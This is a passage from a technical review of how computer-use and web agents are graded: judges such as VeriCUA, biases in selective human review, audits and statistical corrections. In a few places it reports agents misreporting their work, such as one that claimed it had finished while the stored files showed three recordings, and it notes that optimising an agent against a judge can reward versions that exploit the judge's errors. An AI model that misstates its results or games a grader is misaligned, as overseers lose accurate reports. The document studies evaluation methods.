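Screenshots can't show whether a file was saved correctly if the agent never opened it afterwards. Müller describes a related problem at Browser Use, the company he runs, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*. Its agent now writes code and calls websites' APIs, so it can collect thousands of items that never appear on screen. Judges that rely on screenshots treat this data as invented.

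Müller's team built a judge that is itself an agent and used it to grade all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks. The company reports a 97% success rate. Müller says the team aligned the judge with human graders but gives no agreement rate. The team also used the judge's verdicts to improve the agent being graded, through an automated loop that kept trying new versions. Such a loop can favour versions that exploit the judge's mistakes. The team also tested the agent on new tasks, but this doesn't remove the risk if the same judge grades them.

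Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, published in October, describe a judge that can inspect the machine after the agent has finished. It works in four stages:

1. **Inspect the context.** The judge finds out which applications, folders and databases are available.
2. **Write requirements.** It uses the instruction and this context to list what must be true for the task to succeed.
3. **Look for evidence.** It takes new screenshots, opens files or queries databases, and uses each result to decide what to check next.
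4. **Apply fixed rules.** It passes the run if every mandatory requirement has support and fails it if any has been refuted. Otherwise, it abstains.

The Universal Verifier writes its criteria before seeing anything beyond the task, whereas VeriCUA inspects the application first. If the task is to save a note, the judge learns from this inspection where the application stores notes. The criteria still require only that the note exists with the right text, so the agent doesn't fail for saving it in an unexpected folder.

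VeriCUA distinguishes evidence about the machine's state, such as the contents of a file, from the agent's own claims and records of what it tried to do. It can use a claim to decide where to look, but a claim alone can't satisfy a requirement. In one test, an agent that had to record one video reported that it had finished, but the stored files showed three recordings. VeriCUA marked the run as a failure, while both judges it was compared with passed it.

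Sun and colleagues used each benchmark's official script as the reference and counted abstentions as failures:

| Environment | Accuracy, screenshot judge | Accuracy, VeriCUA | FPR, screenshot judge | FPR, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% | 79.5% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 86.4% | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

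The screenshot judge is a weak baseline because it receives only the instruction and the last screenshot. The official scripts used as the reference also make errors. Sun and colleagues say that the scripts wrongly rejected about 18 of the 28 OSWorld runs counted as VeriCUA's false positives. Counting those runs as successes would lower its false-positive rate from 13.9% to about 5.5%.

Access to stored data mainly helped VeriCUA recognise successes. On AndroidWorld, it could decide only 45% of runs when limited to the screen, and it passed 57.6% of the successful runs. With access to stored data, it decided 82% and passed 87.9% of the successful runs. It wrongly passed three failed runs in each case.

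Treating abstentions as failures makes the reported success rate too low. On OSWorld, the official script gave the agent a success rate of 44.3%, while VeriCUA's verdicts gave about 39%. A benchmark that uses a judge that can abstain should report the abstentions separately.

VeriCUA's advantage is smaller when it has only a recording of the run. On 1,019 human-graded recordings, it was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a judge that made a single call to the same model and 89.7% for that simpler judge with Claude Opus 4.8. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the same-model judge and 69.7% for the Opus 4.8 judge. On these recordings, VeriCUA used about ten times as many tokens as three simpler judges combined.

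A simpler judge can also improve if it has a reference answer. *Back to Basics* (2026) took its reference answers from human recordings of each task. The judge matched human verdicts on 92.2% of the agents' task outcomes, while scripts matched them on 88.9%. The 95% intervals overlap widely, so the judge may not be better than the scripts. This method also requires a person to complete every task first, and many tasks on live websites have no stable answer to record.

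### Tools do not help every model

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether judges benefit from being able to search a recording themselves. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar desktop tasks. Swapping the instructions within a pair produced failures in which the work looked competent but didn't match the request. In one example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then colours and exports it correctly. Half of the 1,373 test cases have at least 121 steps.

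The table shows some results from the 528 harder cases. Judges with tools could choose which screenshots to open, while the others received the recording in a single call. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two preceding columns. The last column is the calculated success rate each judge would report if exactly half the runs had succeeded.

| Judge | Tools | Valid runs passed | Invalid runs failed | Balanced accuracy | Reported rate if truth is 50% |
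|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Yes | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | No | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | No | 95.2% | 43.9% | 69.5% | 76% |

Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by 12.3 points but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's by 7.2 points. A judge with tools has to decide what to inspect and when it has enough evidence, and some models seem to do this badly.

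These error rates may not apply to ordinary agent runs. Lù and colleagues chose the harder cases because three other models often got them wrong, and real agents make clumsier mistakes than people competently doing a slightly different task. On the easier cases, Claude Opus 4.7 with tools reached a balanced accuracy of 94.6%.

The harder cases nevertheless show why a single accuracy figure isn't enough to choose a judge. Without tools, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 35B differ by less than one point in balanced accuracy. But if half of the runs had succeeded, the reported success rate would be 38% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 76% with Qwen.

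## Sending only some runs to human reviewers

In selective review, people re-grade only some of the runs that a script or judge has already graded. This saves days of work, but wrong verdicts on the other runs still count toward the success rate. The rule for choosing runs can therefore affect the result as much as how carefully people review them.

### What each rule can find

| Runs that people review | Errors they can correct | Errors that remain |
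|---|---|---|
| Failures only | Successes the grader rejected | All failed runs the grader passed |
| Passes only | Failed runs the grader passed | All successes the grader rejected |
| Uncertain cases | Errors the grader had doubts about | Confident errors of both kinds |
| Disagreements between two graders | Errors that only one grader made | Errors that both graders made |
| A random sample of passes and of failures | A small share of both kinds | Most errors, but the sample shows how common they are |
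| Everything | Both kinds | The reviewers' own mistakes |

Reviewing only the failures is convenient because engineers already read those runs to find out what to fix. It also leaves fewer runs to review when the agent succeeds on most tasks. In the first section's example of 600 runs, the judge failed 189 and passed 411, so reviewers would have less than half as many failures to check as passes.

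### Why reviewing one kind of verdict biases the rate

Suppose the reviewers are always right. After the review, wrong verdicts remain only among the runs they didn't see. Each wrong pass left in place adds one run to the count of successes, and each wrong failure removes one. With N runs and a true success rate of p,

rate after review = p + (wrong passes left − wrong failures left) / N

If people review all the failures, no wrong failures are left. The wrong passes are still there, and they make up a share (1 − p)FPR of all runs:

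rate after reviewing failures = p + (1 − p)FPR

The added term can't be negative, so this rate is never below the truth. If people review all the passes instead, only the wrong failures are left, and they make up a share p × FNR:

rate after reviewing passes = p − p × FNR = p(1 − FNR)

This rate is never above the truth. In the example, where the judge wrongly rejected 63 successes and wrongly passed 54 failures, the rules give:

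| Review rule | Runs reviewed | Successes counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 411 | 68.5% |
| Failures only | 189 | 474 | 79.0% |
| Passes only | 411 | 357 | 59.5% |
| Everything | 600 | 420 | 70.0% |

Sending only the failed runs to human reviewers can make the reported success rate less accurate. Without any review, the rate is 1.5 points too low. Reviewing the failures corrects 63 of the 117 wrong verdicts but leaves the rate nine points too high, because the 63 wrong failures had been cancelling out the wrong passes. The review still helps an engineer who wants to know which tasks the agent failed, since fewer individual verdicts are wrong.

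Reviewing failures brings the reported success rate closer to the true rate only when there are more than twice as many wrong failures as wrong passes. If an agent truly succeeds on 90% of the 600 tasks, the same judge would produce 81 wrong failures and 18 wrong passes, and reviewing the failures would raise the reported rate from 79.5% to 93%. If the agent's true rate were 20%, reviewing the failures would raise the reported rate from 41% to 44%, while reviewing the passes would lower it to 17%.

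The bias also favours weaker agents, because they have more failures that the judge can wrongly pass. If humans reviewed only the runs the judge failed, agents with true success rates of 60% and 80% would appear at 72% and 86%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 14.

### Browser Use and Convergence

Browser Use's 2024 WebVoyager result came from a review of this kind. Browser Use reported a success rate of 89.1% on the tasks it kept after removing those it considered impossible. Zunic writes that the team took the existing WebVoyager code, changed the prompts slightly and let the judge answer "unknown" when it wasn't sure. People then re-graded the runs marked "unknown" or "failed", while runs marked as successes kept that verdict.

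The company said it used human reviewers because the default WebVoyager evaluator "is not good". That is a sound reason to review the runs the evaluator passed as well as those it failed. Akkil and colleagues object that the procedure inherently favours higher success rates because nobody checked for wrong passes. They work for a competitor, but the derivation above supports their objection.

The procedure would miss the invented answers that WebVoyager's evaluator tends to accept, because runs marked "success" would never reach a reviewer. Xue and colleagues suggest that such answers may have contributed to high published results, including Browser Use's.

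The "unknown" option may have reduced the problem by sending some doubtful passes to people. Zunic doesn't report how many runs the judge marked "unknown" or how many verdicts the reviewers changed, but lists more transparency about the manually labelled runs as future work. The reviewers also worked for the company, and changing a "failed" verdict could only raise its score.

Convergence, which reported 82% on 640 WebVoyager tasks, seems to have used a more balanced procedure. Akkil and colleagues describe it as automatic grading from 15 screenshots plus a full manual check. If people checked every run and their verdict was final, they could correct both kinds of error. But elsewhere Akkil and colleagues group Convergence with Browser Use as having combined automatic grading with selective review, so it isn't entirely clear whether people checked every run. The seven-point difference between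 the two companies' results doesn't measure the effect of the review, because they tested different agents on different selections of tasks.

Browser Use has since described another approach in Yue's *How we built scalable evaluation infrastructure for AI web agents*. The company reports that its judge, which must answer true or false, matched human labels on 87% of 200 runs. Yue calls the judge "unbiased when wrong" and says that repeating tasks and judgments reduces the effect of its mistakes. Repetition averages out random mistakes, but not mistakes the judge makes every time.

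Errors that balance on one set of runs may not balance on another. Suppose half of the 200 runs were successes and the judge made 13 errors in each direction, giving an FPR and an FNR of 13%. For an agent with a true success rate of 90%, the same error rates would produce a reported success rate of 79.6%.

### What the 89.1% could mean

The formula for reviewing failures can be turned round to estimate the true rate p from a reported rate R:

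p = (R − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

Here the FPR is the share of truly failed runs that the judge marked as successes, leaving out those it marked "unknown". Applied to 89.1% of 586 tasks, or about 522 successes, the formula gives:

| Assumed FPR | Implied true rate | Implied wrong passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 0 |
| 20% | 86% | 16 |
| 45% | 80% | 52 |
| 60% | 73% | 96 |

The evaluator's actual FPR on these runs is unknown, and the 20% is only an illustration. Rosset and colleagues measured the 45% and 60% rates for WebVoyager's evaluator with GPT-4o, on two sets of runs by other agents. Browser Use's changed prompts and "unknown" option could have lowered its evaluator's FPR, and different mistakes by its agent could have raised or lowered it.

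The table shows how much the result depends on the FPR, which Browser Use didn't publish. An FPR of 39% would bring its true rate down to Convergence's 82%. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. If they accepted some of the failed runs, the true rate would be even lower.

### Reviewing failures when wrong passes are rare

A review of failures works well when the grader almost never passes a failed run. Rosset and colleagues' measurements for two judges, described in the previous section, show how much this matters. Perfect reviewers would have changed the reported rates as follows:

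| Judge and runs | Human-judged rate | No review | Failures reviewed | Passes reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator (GPT-4o), in-house runs | 58% | 63% | 77% | 44% |
| WebVoyager's evaluator (GPT-4o), Browserbase runs | 16% | 64% | 66% | 14% |
| Universal Verifier, in-house runs | 58% | 40% | 58% | 39% |
| Universal Verifier, Browserbase runs | 16% | 18% | 23% | 11% |

On the in-house runs, the Universal Verifier passed only 1% of the failures, so having humans review the runs it failed would bring the success rate almost exactly to the human-graded rate. On the Browserbase runs it passed 8% of the failures, which is still low, but the agent failed so many of those tasks that the wrong passes would leave the reviewed rate almost seven points too high.

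Scripted checks also tend to produce fewer wrong passes than wrong failures, so Gan and colleagues had a better case than Browser Use for reviewing only failures. They set a strict standard for changing a verdict. Reviewers looked first at the site's state and the task's records, then at the screenshots, and never let the agent's own account override that evidence. In one run, the agent entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran it, so the reviewers upheld the failure even though the agent claimed substantial progress in its notes.

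Across four configurations of GPT-5.5, the script passed 192 of 660 runs. Reviewers checked only the 468 failures and found 47 more successes, an average gain of 7.1 points. That gain is too large if some of the 192 passes were wrong. In AgentRewardBench, experts rejected 16.2% of the runs that scripts had passed. The same share here would mean about 31 wrong passes, leaving a net gain of 16 runs, or 2.4 points. But reviewers of OSWorld-Verified found no wrong passes, and if that were also true here, the full gain would stand. Checking the 192 passes would have shown how many were wrong, with less than half the work of checking the 468 failures.

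### Reviewing the cases a judge is unsure about

A rule based on uncertainty can send both passes and failures to human reviewers, so their corrections can raise or lower the reported success rate. The rule needs some sign of doubt from the evaluator, such as an "unknown" verdict, a low confidence score or different answers when it grades the same run several times.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, combines all three. Its judge grades each run three times. The benchmark flags the run for human review if there is no clear majority, if the votes differ, or if the average confidence behind the winning verdict is below 0.8. According to the documentation, the confidence score isn't a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the judge is right 80% of the time.

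Some runs need human review because the automatic grader lacks evidence. In *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026), a comparison of agents that search for datasets, the grader sometimes couldn't read a web page because of its layout or security settings. It marked these cases, about 31% of all retrievals, as "Undetermined", and two of the researchers graded them independently. Leaving them out would have biased the results towards pages that are easy for software to read.

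This rule works less well when the judge has the evidence but misreads it. VeriCUA, for example, can abstain, but some of its confident verdicts are wrong. Sun and colleagues report that when it did decide, it agreed with the official scripts on 95.1% of runs on AndroidWorld, 88.7% on OSWorld and 91.6% on ScienceBoard.

Those figures make it possible to work out what would happen if people reviewed every abstention and always agreed with the official script:

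| Benchmark | Share reviewed | Success rate by official script | Abstentions counted as failures | Abstentions reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 18% | 44.6% | 43.2% | 48.6% |
| OSWorld | 22% | 44.3% | 39.3% | 51.0% |
| ScienceBoard | 30% | 23.7% | 18.3% | 26.0% |

The review would make all three rates too high, and would move the AndroidWorld and OSWorld rates further from the script's figures. Most of VeriCUA's confident errors, including all three on AndroidWorld, were failed runs that it passed. Counting abstentions as failures had hidden the effect of these errors because some of those abstentions were on runs that had succeeded.

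The scripts' verdicts are sometimes wrong too. In a separate check on recorded runs, Sun and colleagues had a model judge cases where the reference label seemed wrong. The model agreed with VeriCUA on 63% of them, with the clearest support on OSWorld. Some of the confident errors counted in the table may therefore be the scripts' mistakes, but any real ones would still not be sent to reviewers.

### Reviewing disagreements between graders

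A second automatic grader can expose mistakes that the original grader made with confidence. This works best when the two use different evidence. For example, *Back to Basics* describes two graders for web agents, scripts that check a website's request log and a language-model judge that also uses the screenshots.

The judge and the scripts disagreed on only 268 of 3,759 runs (about 7%). A person checked a sample of 36 runs that the judge passed and the scripts failed, and agreed with the judge on 34. Having people review the disagreements would therefore correct many of the runs that the scripts wrongly failed.

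The human reviewer also graded a random sample of runs on which the graders agreed, without seeing their verdicts. All 30 shared passes in the sample were correct, but three of the 30 shared failures were successes. If that 10% error rate held for all 2,256 shared failures, about 226 successes would be missed, nearly as many as the runs on which the graders disagreed. Even a perfect review of the disagreements would then leave the success rate about six points too low.

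That estimate rests on three runs, so the true share of wrong shared failures could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Some of these errors may have come from the tasks themselves. The audit found eight tasks with a wrong check or an unnecessary requirement, and the researchers later fixed them.

Using more language models doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. A rule that sent every disagreement to people would have required 681 reviews and still missed those 29 errors. The models' mistakes overlapped so much that their nine votes carried about as much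 information as two independent ones.

Confident errors can overlap even more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with two cheaper models that return a probability for each permitted answer, using essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. When one of the cheaper models, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

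Low-confidence answers were still more often wrong on most of the sets with graded scales, so a reviewer with limited time would do well to start with those. Passing the doubtful cases to one of the cheaper language models raised accuracy by only 2.7 points at most over the best single judge, even though the researchers had chosen the confidence thresholds using the correct answers. People may be a better fallback because they are less likely to share the models' mistakes, but the study didn't test this.

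The agent and the judge can also make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. On a travel site, for example, both might mistake the price per night for the total for the stay. The judge would pass the run confidently, and a second judge might well agree.

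These three studies tested judges on text, so their figures may not apply to recordings of web agents. Graders that inspect different evidence, such as a database and a screenshot, may make fewer of the same errors than several models reading the same text.

### Adding a random draw

A random draw gives every run some chance of review, including those on which all the graders are confident and agree. *Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing long agent runs, classifies the work of sub-agents and sends a classification for review when confidence or agreement between votes is below 0.6. It also gives each item a 5% chance of being selected at random. By default, the reviewer is the language model that made the original classification, so it may repeat its mistake, but the same selection rule would work with human reviewers.

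A 5% draw is too small to correct the success rate by itself. In the 600-run example, it would select about 21 of the 411 passes, including around three of the 54 wrong ones. Correcting those three would lower the rate by only half a percentage point, so they are mainly useful for estimating how many wrong passes remain. Transect also sets no minimum number of items, and a draw from only 40 items has a 13% chance of selecting none.

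Human checks don't have to change individual verdicts. TinyFish compared four web agents in May 2026 and had GPT-4o grade every run. It reports a manual audit for known judge biases but no reclassification. This avoids correcting errors in only one direction, but the published success rate still includes all of the judge's mistakes.

Mixing randomly chosen passes in with the failures also helps reviewers judge each run on its merits. When a team reviews only failures, the reviewers know that the grader failed every run they see. They may look for reasons to overturn that verdict or defer to it, as some annotators in Rosset and colleagues' experiment may have done. In the example, the evaluator could add 60 random passes to the 189 failures, remove the verdicts and shuffle the runs. The reviewers would find about eight wrong passes among the 60, a clear sign that the 79.0% is too high.

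## Auditing a grader and correcting the success rate

An evaluator can estimate the true success rate and its margin of error by having people re-grade a random sample of the runs that the grader passed and another of the runs it failed, then counting the grader's mistakes in each.

### Drawing and grading the sample

An audit takes six steps:

1. Finish work on the judge's prompt or the script before drawing the sample. If the evaluator later changes the grader to fix mistakes found in the audit, the audit no longer measures the new version.
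2. Separate all the runs into passes and failures.
3. Draw a fixed number from each group with a random number generator.
4. Remove the verdicts and the judge's reasoning, then shuffle the two groups together.
5. Have at least two people grade each run independently, and a third settle any disagreement.
6. Match the human verdicts to the original ones. Count how many passes held and how many failures were really successes.

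An evaluator who picks runs that look doubtful will overestimate the grader's error rate, and one who picks short, easy runs will underestimate it. Hiding the grader's verdicts keeps reviewers from deferring to them, as Browserbase's annotators may have done.

Some sampled runs won't contain enough evidence for anyone to tell whether the agent succeeded. Dropping them is risky because the grader may make more mistakes on those runs. It is safer to calculate the success rate twice, counting them first as successes and then as failures.

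### Estimating the true rate of 600 runs

In the running example, the judge passed 411 of 600 runs (68.5%) and failed 189 (31.5%). Suppose reviewers grade 60 runs from each group. They uphold 52 of the passes and find 20 successes among the failures. The evaluator applies each share to the whole group it came from:

estimated true rate = 0.685 × 52/60 + 0.315 × 20/60 = 69.9%

The true rate in this example is 70%, so the estimate is very close, although the reviewers graded only a fifth of the runs. Dividing the 72 successes by the 120 audited runs would give 60%, which is too low because runs the grader marked as failures make up half the sample but less than a third of all runs.

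The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the evaluator drew a different sample. Each group contributes its share of successes times its share of failures, divided by the number reviewed and weighted by the square of the group's size:

standard error = √(0.685² × 0.867 × 0.133 / 60 + 0.315² × 0.333 × 0.667 / 60) = 3.6 points

The 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, is 63% to 77%. The judge's figure of 68.5% is well inside it, so this audit gives no reason to change the reported success rate, even though the judge got 28 of the 120 verdicts wrong. The interval excludes 79%, the rate that reviewing only the failures would have produced.

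The formula fails when an audit finds no errors in either group, because it then gives a standard error of zero. If an audit of 60 passes finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 6%. Lee and colleagues handle this in their intervals by adding one success and one failure to each count, so 60 out of 60 becomes 61 out of 62.

### Dividing a reviewing budget

The best split sends more reviews to the larger group and to the group with the more mixed results. The number of reviews for each group should be proportional to

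group's share of all runs × √(share of successes × share of failures)

That gives 0.233 for the passes and 0.148 for the failures, so a budget of 120 reviews would cover 73 passes and 47 failures. An even split is almost as good:

| Passes reviewed | Failures reviewed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 47 | 3.5 points |
| 60 | 60 | 3.6 points |
| 110 | 10 | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 110 | 7.5 points |

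The evaluator doesn't know the shares of successes in advance but can estimate them from a pilot of 10 or 20 runs in each group. The gain over an even split is small, so a pilot is worthwhile mainly when one group is much larger than the other.

If the evaluator ignored the judge and had people grade 120 runs drawn from all 600, the standard error would be 4.2 points. Matching the audit's standard error of 3.6 points would take about 165 reviews, so using the judge's verdicts reduces the number of reviews needed by about 45, and a more accurate judge would reduce it further.

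Comparing two agents requires an audit of each. With 120 reviews per agent, the standard error of the difference is about five points, so the audits could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many reviews, or fewer if the sample would cover a large share of the runs.

### An audit of a hospital benchmark

Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) audited their judge in a similar way in *HEALTHADMINBENCH*. Their benchmark has 135 administrative tasks on simulated hospital and insurance websites, such as requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment. Scripts check 1,177 subtasks, and GPT-5.4 judges the other 521, which include written notes and reasons for an appeal.

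The researchers drew 30 subtasks that the judge, GPT-5.4, had marked as passed and 30 that it had marked as failed. Two of four reviewers graded each subtask without seeing the judge's verdict or reasoning. The two reviewers agreed on 56 of the 60 subtasks, or 93.3% (95% interval 83.8% to 98.2%). Of the 120 reviews, 112 matched the judge, which is also 93.3%. The 95% interval for that figure, 87.4% to 97.1%, is somewhat too narrow because it treats two reviews of the same subtask as independent.

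Bedi and colleagues don't report how many of the judge's errors were wrong passes, but their counts imply that at most one of its 30 passes was clearly wrong. The two reviewers disagreed with each other on four subtasks, and on each of these one reviewer must have disagreed with the judge. That accounts for four of the eight disagreements with the judge. The other four must come from two subtasks on which both reviewers contradicted it. The reviewers agreed on 30 successes and 26 failures, and these totals are possible only if at least one of those two subtasks was a success that the judge had failed.

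This is a good result for subtasks, but an agent completes a task only by passing every subtask in it. GPT-5.4 judges about four subtasks in the average task. If it were wrong on 3.6% to 6.7% of them, and its errors were independent, about 13% to 23% of tasks would contain at least one wrong verdict. Fewer tasks would get the wrong overall result, since many of those with a wrong verdict fail on another subtask anyway. The audit covered only runs by Claude Opus 4.6 that used a structured list of page elements, while most of the published results come from agents that worked from screenshots.

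An audit should report wrong passes and wrong failures separately because they can cancel out. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), people and a language model graded 245 desktop runs in which agents resumed a task after an earlier mistake. The people and the model each passed 29 runs (11.8%), but only 22 runs were passed by both. The model wrongly passed seven runs and wrongly failed seven others. At the same error rates, the model's grades would give a success rate of 47% for an agent that truly succeeded on 60% of its tasks.

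### Partial verification bias

Medical researchers use the term "partial verification bias" for the error that comes from pooling an uneven sample. Patients who test positive are more likely to have the biopsy or scan that settles the diagnosis. A study that includes only patients who had the biopsy or scan has too few of the sick people whom the test missed, so it overstates the share of sick people that the test detects. It also understates the share of healthy people that the test clears. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

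The 120-run audit would have the same problem if the evaluator calculated the judge's error rates directly from it. The judge marked 20 of the sample's 72 successes as failures and passed eight of its 48 failures. These counts give an FNR of 28% and an FPR of 17%, but the judge's real rates are 15% and 30%. The bias is in the opposite direction from the medical example because this sample contains too many runs that the judge marked as failures.

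Begg and Greenes's method starts with the share of true cases among the positive results and among the negative results, then applies each share to everyone who had that result. Here, each audited pass represents 6.85 runs (411/60) and each audited failure represents 3.15 (189/60):

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated successes | 52 × 6.85 = 356 | 20 × 3.15 = 63 |
| Estimated failures | 8 × 6.85 = 55 | 40 × 3.15 = 126 |

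The FNR is now 63/419, or 15%, and the FPR is 55/181, or 30%.

The method assumes that, within each group, a run's chance of being reviewed doesn't depend on whether the verdict was right. Choosing runs at random within each group guarantees this. If reviewers skip runs with 100 screenshots, and the judge makes more mistakes on those, weighting by verdict won't correct the estimate. No weighting can correct it if the evaluator reviewed no passes.

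### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator who already knows a grader's error rates can correct a success rate without a new audit. The first section showed that the reported rate R depends on the true rate p:

R = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

Collecting the terms that contain p gives R − FPR = p(1 − FNR − FPR), and so

p = (R − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction for medical screening. In the running example it gives (0.685 − 0.30) / 0.55, or 70%.

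The formula gives 69.9% with the weighted error rates from the audit, but would give 93% with the unweighted rates of 28% and 17%. The 69.9% matches the earlier estimate because it is the same calculation in another form, so the formula is useful mainly when the error rates come from somewhere else, such as an earlier audit of the same judge.

Reusing error rates makes the corrected success rate less precise. The formula's denominator, 1 − FNR − FPR, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. Because the formula divides every sampling error by J, an error of one point in the reported rate becomes 1.8 points when J is 0.55 and ten points when J is 0.1.

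If the evaluator measured the judge's error rates earlier, on 60 true successes and 60 true failures, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of 7.5 points for the corrected rate. That is twice the standard error of the fresh audit, which uses the same number of human reviews (120). It is also larger than the standard error from ignoring the judge and having humans grade 120 of the new runs.

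Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be to avoid this. A judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time before their correction can beat human grading alone, even with an unlimited number of judged runs. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none met their condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

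### Error rates from the wrong runs

A worse problem arises when the borrowed error rates don't fit the runs. WebJudge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 32.2% on 298 Online-Mind2Web runs. Rosset and colleagues measured WebJudge's error rates on three sets of runs by the same agent, and each set implies a different corrected rate:

| Source of the error rates | FPR | FNR | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
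| 106 Online-Mind2Web runs, graded by Browserbase's annotators | 40% | 12% | −16% |
| 140 runs on another benchmark, graded by in-house experts | 22% | 33% | 23% |
| The same 298 runs, graded by the Universal Verifier | 23% | 17% | 15% |

A negative success rate is impossible, so the 40% false-positive rate cannot apply to WebJudge's grading of these 298 runs. A judge that passes 40% of failed runs would report a success rate of about 40% even for an agent that failed every task, and would report 32.2% only by chance.

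Sampling error explains part of the mismatch. The 106 runs include about 89 failures, so the true FPR could plausibly be as low as 30%. At that FPR, the corrected success rate would be only about 4%. The two sets may also contain different kinds of mistakes, and their reference verdicts came from different graders.

The 15% in the last row is close to the 15.8% that the Universal Verifier gave these runs because the formula recovers the success rate given by the reference used to measure the error rates. The agreement therefore doesn't confirm either figure. If the Universal Verifier is too strict, the corrected rate is too low.

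An evaluator can catch the worst cases by checking that the reported rate lies between the FPR and 1 − FNR, allowing for sampling error. The second row passes this check but may still be wrong, so it is still necessary to audit some of the runs that produced the published rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many automatic verdicts with a few human ones. It takes the grader's success rate on all the runs and adds the average difference between the people and the grader on a random sample:

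estimate = grader's rate on all runs + (human rate − grader's rate) on the sample

Suppose the evaluator draws 120 of the 600 runs without looking at the verdicts. The judge passed 82 of them, and human graders pass 84. The corrected estimate is the judge's overall rate of 68.5% plus 2/120, or 70.2%. If the judge had made 24 mistakes in the sample, the standard error would be about 4.1 points, barely better than the 4.2 points from using the human verdicts alone, because a judge that is wrong this often adds little information.

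A 2024 refinement called PPI++ gives less weight to a poor judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it for a success rate as

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all runs − grader's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value in this example is about 0.54, which reduces the standard error to 3.5 points. The simpler audit of 60 passes and 60 failures had a standard error of 3.6 points, so it is nearly as precise when the judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts. Prediction-powered inference has a clearer advantage when the judge gives scores, because there are no natural groups to sample from.

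Researchers have recently adapted these methods to language-model judges. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for yes-or-no verdicts, especially when the judge is poor. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to rankings. *Who Drifted* (2026) covers repeated testing, where a score may change because the system changed or because the judge did.

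Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the human-graded runs have a different success rate from the new ones. In the running example, the same judge would report a 41% success rate for an agent whose true rate is 20%. Reusing the shares from the earlier audit (52/60 and 20/60) would give an estimate of 55%, because far more of this agent's passes are wrong. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct 20%, but only if the judge's FPR and FNR are the same for this agent and the audited one.

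### Correcting a comparison between agents

That assumption often fails for web agents. Using the Universal Verifier as the reference, Rosset and colleagues found that WebJudge had a false positive rate of 23% on Fara-7B's Online-Mind2Web runs but 49% on a GPT-5 agent's. WebJudge gave the GPT-5 agent a success rate of 62.0%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 48.6%. Correcting WebJudge's figure with the error rates measured on Fara-7B moves it in the wrong direction, to 65%. The correction also widens the gap between the two agents from about 30 points to 50, compared with 33 under the Universal Verifier.

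Fiedler shows that a shared correction can even pick the wrong winner with apparent confidence. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more biology questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
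| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma (J = 0.09) than Qwen (J = 0.38). Only PPI++ ranked the two models correctly, but its estimate of the gap between them was three times too large.

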